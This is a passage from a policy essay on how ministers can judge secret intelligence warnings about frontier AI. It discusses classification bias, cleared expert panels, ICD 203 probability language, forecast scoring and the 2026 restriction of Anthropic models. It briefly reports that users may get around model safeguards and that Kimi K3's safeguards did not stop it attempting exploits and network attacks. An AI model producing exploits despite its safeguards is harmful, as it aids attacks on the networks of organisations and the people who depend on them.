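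*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports a smaller gap across both papers, 7.46 against 6.93. If the two groups of students were the same size, these averages imply that the stamp made almost no difference for the State Department's paper. The effect may therefore depend on who wrote the document.

In the third experiment, people again rated a National Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions that relied on secret information. A politician who cites secret intelligence may therefore get credit for a decision whether or not the intelligence is any good.

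The first two experiments used members of the public and students, so officials who read secret documents every day may react differently. Dick Heuer, a former CIA analyst, raised another objection in a comment on Richey's article, asking what evidence there was that people are wrong to trust a classified report more than a newspaper. The experiments can't answer that because they kept the information the same and changed only the label. They show that people respond to the label, but they don't show that secret information is usually worse.

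Agencies classify a great deal of information, not only their best, so the classified label is a poor sign of quality. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, reports that the annual cost of security classification rose from $8.65 billion in 2007 to $18.39 billion in 2017.

A minister should assess secret evidence by asking how the source knew, whether the source has been right before and whether anything else supports the claim. This would be better than discounting all secret evidence by a fixed amount, which would penalise good intelligence as much as bad. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, studied how 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts used such cues. An aide could also retype the main evidence without its classification markings and mix it with public evidence,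 so that the minister judges each piece before learning which were secret.

### Let cleared practitioners see the evidence

Policymakers can learn most directly whether secret evidence would change practitioners' minds by showing it to some of them. The US government has long done this through JASON, an independent advisory group of about 70 scholars, according to a contract notice from Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon office. Access to secrets has not always made JASON's members agree with the people they advise. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that in 1967 some members were alarmed by the conclusion drawn from war games that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam.

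But JASON depends on agencies that may not like its advice. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to cancel its contract. The Federation of American Scientists (2019), a policy research group, saw this as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, then sought to take over the contract. JASON survived, but in 2026 the Pentagon was again looking for an organisation to manage it, because the existing contract was due to expire in August.

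Government testers provide another kind of check, because they examine the model rather than intelligence about who might use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI can give practitioners and officials the same technical facts, but only if they can publish them. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI did publish its joint test of Kimi K3 that July, though that was a Chinese model.

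In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) their new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. AISI still published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so it had not lost access to every new American model. But a UK minister can't count on having an independent British test when making an urgent decision.

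Under the June order, the director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that even the voluntary testing framework, which officials finalised in August, was still unpublished on 10 September. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers. But they depend on Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would probably be a better check on AI companies than on the NSA.

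The NNSA has also worked directly with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as reactors or medicine. The work combined the agency's knowledge of which details were dangerous with Anthropic's knowledge of how to build the program. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. Building it was easier than judging a disputed warning, because both sides already agreed on what they wanted to prevent.

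A serious objection to relying on cleared experts is that an agency may choose people who already share its outlook, and those who distrust it may never apply. An expert who criticises the agency can also lose access and future work. JASON avoids part of this problem by insisting on choosing its own members, as the Federation of American Scientists explains, although the government still decides who gets a clearance. Paying a panel from a budget the agency doesn't control would also help, as would including someone who has publicly doubted the warning.

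The panel's members could also write down their estimates privately before and after reading the file. If their median rose from 5% to 30%, the secret evidence would have raised the odds about eightfold. If it hardly moved, the agency's claim that the file would persuade sceptics would look weak. The government could often publish both medians without revealing anything about its sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 meeting on AI and biology suggested a similar division, with public findings for accountability and protected channels for sensitive details.

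A panel may still disagree, as the bird-flu board did when it split 12 to 6 after all its members had been offered the same briefing. But a minister learns more from hearing that cleared experts disagree than from hearing only that the evidence is secret and alarming.

### Record forecasts and dissent

American intelligence agencies already have rules for expressing uncertainty, in a directive called ICD 203. Congress demanded better standards after the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which had used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and gives each term a range:

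| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the invented example, the danger after the warning would be "very unlikely" if officials often gave false alarms and a "roughly even chance" if they rarely did.

The directive separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst may think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one source. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also state their main assumptions, consider other explanations and name signs that would change their minds. If agencies disagree significantly, analysts should tell readers.

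In practice, analysts follow the rules loosely. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without a percentage. Those words are in the directive's table, but a reader can't be sure that the analyst meant them as the table defines them.

The ICD 203 scale also goes no lower than 1%, which is a serious gap for rare disasters. The forecasters who saw the results of the laboratory trial put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%. The scale has no term for a risk that low, and "almost no chance" would suggest one at least five times higher. Policymakers should ask for a numerical estimate of the risk of such events.

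Practitioners, too, should make forecasts that someone can check, because nobody can score a claim that a risk is "overhyped". A security researcher could instead give a 10% chance that criminals will use a zero-day discovered by AI against more than 100 organisations by the end of June 2027, and an official might give 40%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.81 and 0.36 if it happens, and 0.01 and 0.16 if it doesn't. One result would prove little, but after a few dozen such questions, future ministers would have some idea whose forecasts to trust.

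### Choose actions that hold up under either view

A policymaker doesn't always need to know whether the practitioner or the official is right about how likely a harm is. Further argument about the probability is useful only if one estimate is high enough to justify the precaution and the other is not.

Some precautions are cheap or useful enough to be worth taking even if practitioners' estimates of the risk are right. The White House order of June 2026, for example, directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Those tools would help against a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks and against the criminals who already attack hospitals. The migration called for in the December cryptography warnings is another example. As Segal points out, people had known about it for a while but had not prepared for it.

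A badly designed measure can do harm, even if it is the kind that participants in the meeting on AI and biology called "no-regret". BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities, often gave false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. The false alarms undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

Expensive measures need a review date, and preferably an expiry date. An official who cancels an open-ended restriction risks being blamed for the next attack, whereas if the restriction expires automatically, its supporters have to show that it is still worth the expense.

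### Limiting the release of a hacking model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By 1 July it had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

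Suppose a minister has a week to make a similar choice. Practitioners can say whether the model could break into defended networks and whether freely available models could do nearly as much. Intelligence officials can say who is likely to use it. The minister has to decide how much defensive work to give up for more safety.

The minister first estimates a 5% chance that foreign attackers will use the model for a serious attack within 90 days. A warning from intelligence officials raises that estimate to 14% if they often give false alarms and to 49% if they rarely do.

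Before relying on a classified warning, policymakers can ask what kind of evidence supports it. If the claim is that users have found a way around a model's safeguards, testers can check it within days, and the fact that it is classified doesn't make it more convincing. If the evidence is an intercepted plan to misuse the model, outside practitioners can't verify the plan, but practitioners with security clearance can assess whether the model would make it work.

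The minister then asks officials and cleared practitioners to write down two probabilities each, one for an attack if the model stays available and one for an attack if the government restricts it. With both numbers, the minister can see how much each person expects the restriction to help. For example, an official who answers 30% and 27% is very worried about an attack but expects the restriction to reduce the risk by only a tenth, perhaps because attackers could use another model.

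Policymakers could choose staged access, which would let in vetted users first, or a full suspension, which would stop everyone, including defenders. Suppose that a serious attack would cost $10 billion. Staged access would cut the chance of one by a tenth and cost $40 million, and suspension would cut it by a fifth and cost $500 million. These figures are invented. The table shows each option's expected benefit minus its cost.

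| Chance of an attack with no restriction | Staged access | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | −$400 million |
| 14% | $100 million | −$220 million |
| 49% | $450 million | $480 million |

Staged access is worthwhile at all three probabilities, and suspension is slightly better only at 49%. The minister should therefore choose staged access unless there is good evidence that the officials rarely give false alarms. But this depends on how much each option would prevent. If suspension halved the chance of an attack instead of cutting it by a fifth, it would also be the better choice at 14%. The minister may learn more by asking how much each option would prevent than by arguing further about the probability.

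The review date should depend on how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. The downloadable Kimi K3 took about three months to match one of Mythos Preview's results but still lagged on exploits, so a restriction on the stronger model could have remained useful for longer. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. A review after 90 days would be reasonable, or sooner if a downloadable model caught up on exploits, because the restriction would then mostly keep the stronger model from defenders.

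The American suspension in June may have been a sensible pause while officials investigated. But the government published no reason, forecast or review date, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented an attack or was a false alarm. That secrecy could make companies less willing to cooperate, and the June executive order relies on developers volunteering their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects industry compliance.

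### Where the method fails

The method takes time, so governments have to do much of the work in advance. Practitioners may need months to get a clearance, and a useful record of forecasts takes years to build. A minister who learns that an attack has begun can't assemble a panel and has to rely on whatever the government prepared earlier.

Someone who opposes a precaution can also stall it, because they can always ask for another review while the existing evidence goes out of date. One participant in the meeting on AI and biology noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Practitioners may therefore agree on an accurate assessment of a model that attackers no longer use.

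Scoring forecasts does little to settle arguments about very rare disasters, because decades without one are compatible with very different probabilities. Forecasters can build a record on smaller events, such as laboratory results or software attacks, but predicting those well doesn't guarantee good judgment about a pandemic.

Review dates don't help with decisions that nobody can reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can't recall every copy three months later. It can end a mistaken delay, so a policymaker has some reason to wait for better evidence before allowing the release, though people the model would have helped go without it in the meantime.

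Sometimes no action suits both sides. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, and more accurate probabilities would not have settled who should make the final decision. The method also can't protect a policymaker from officials who deliberately misrepresent the evidence. Applying Bayes' rule to false evidence gives a precise but wrong probability, and a policymaker without a clearance may be unable to detect the error.
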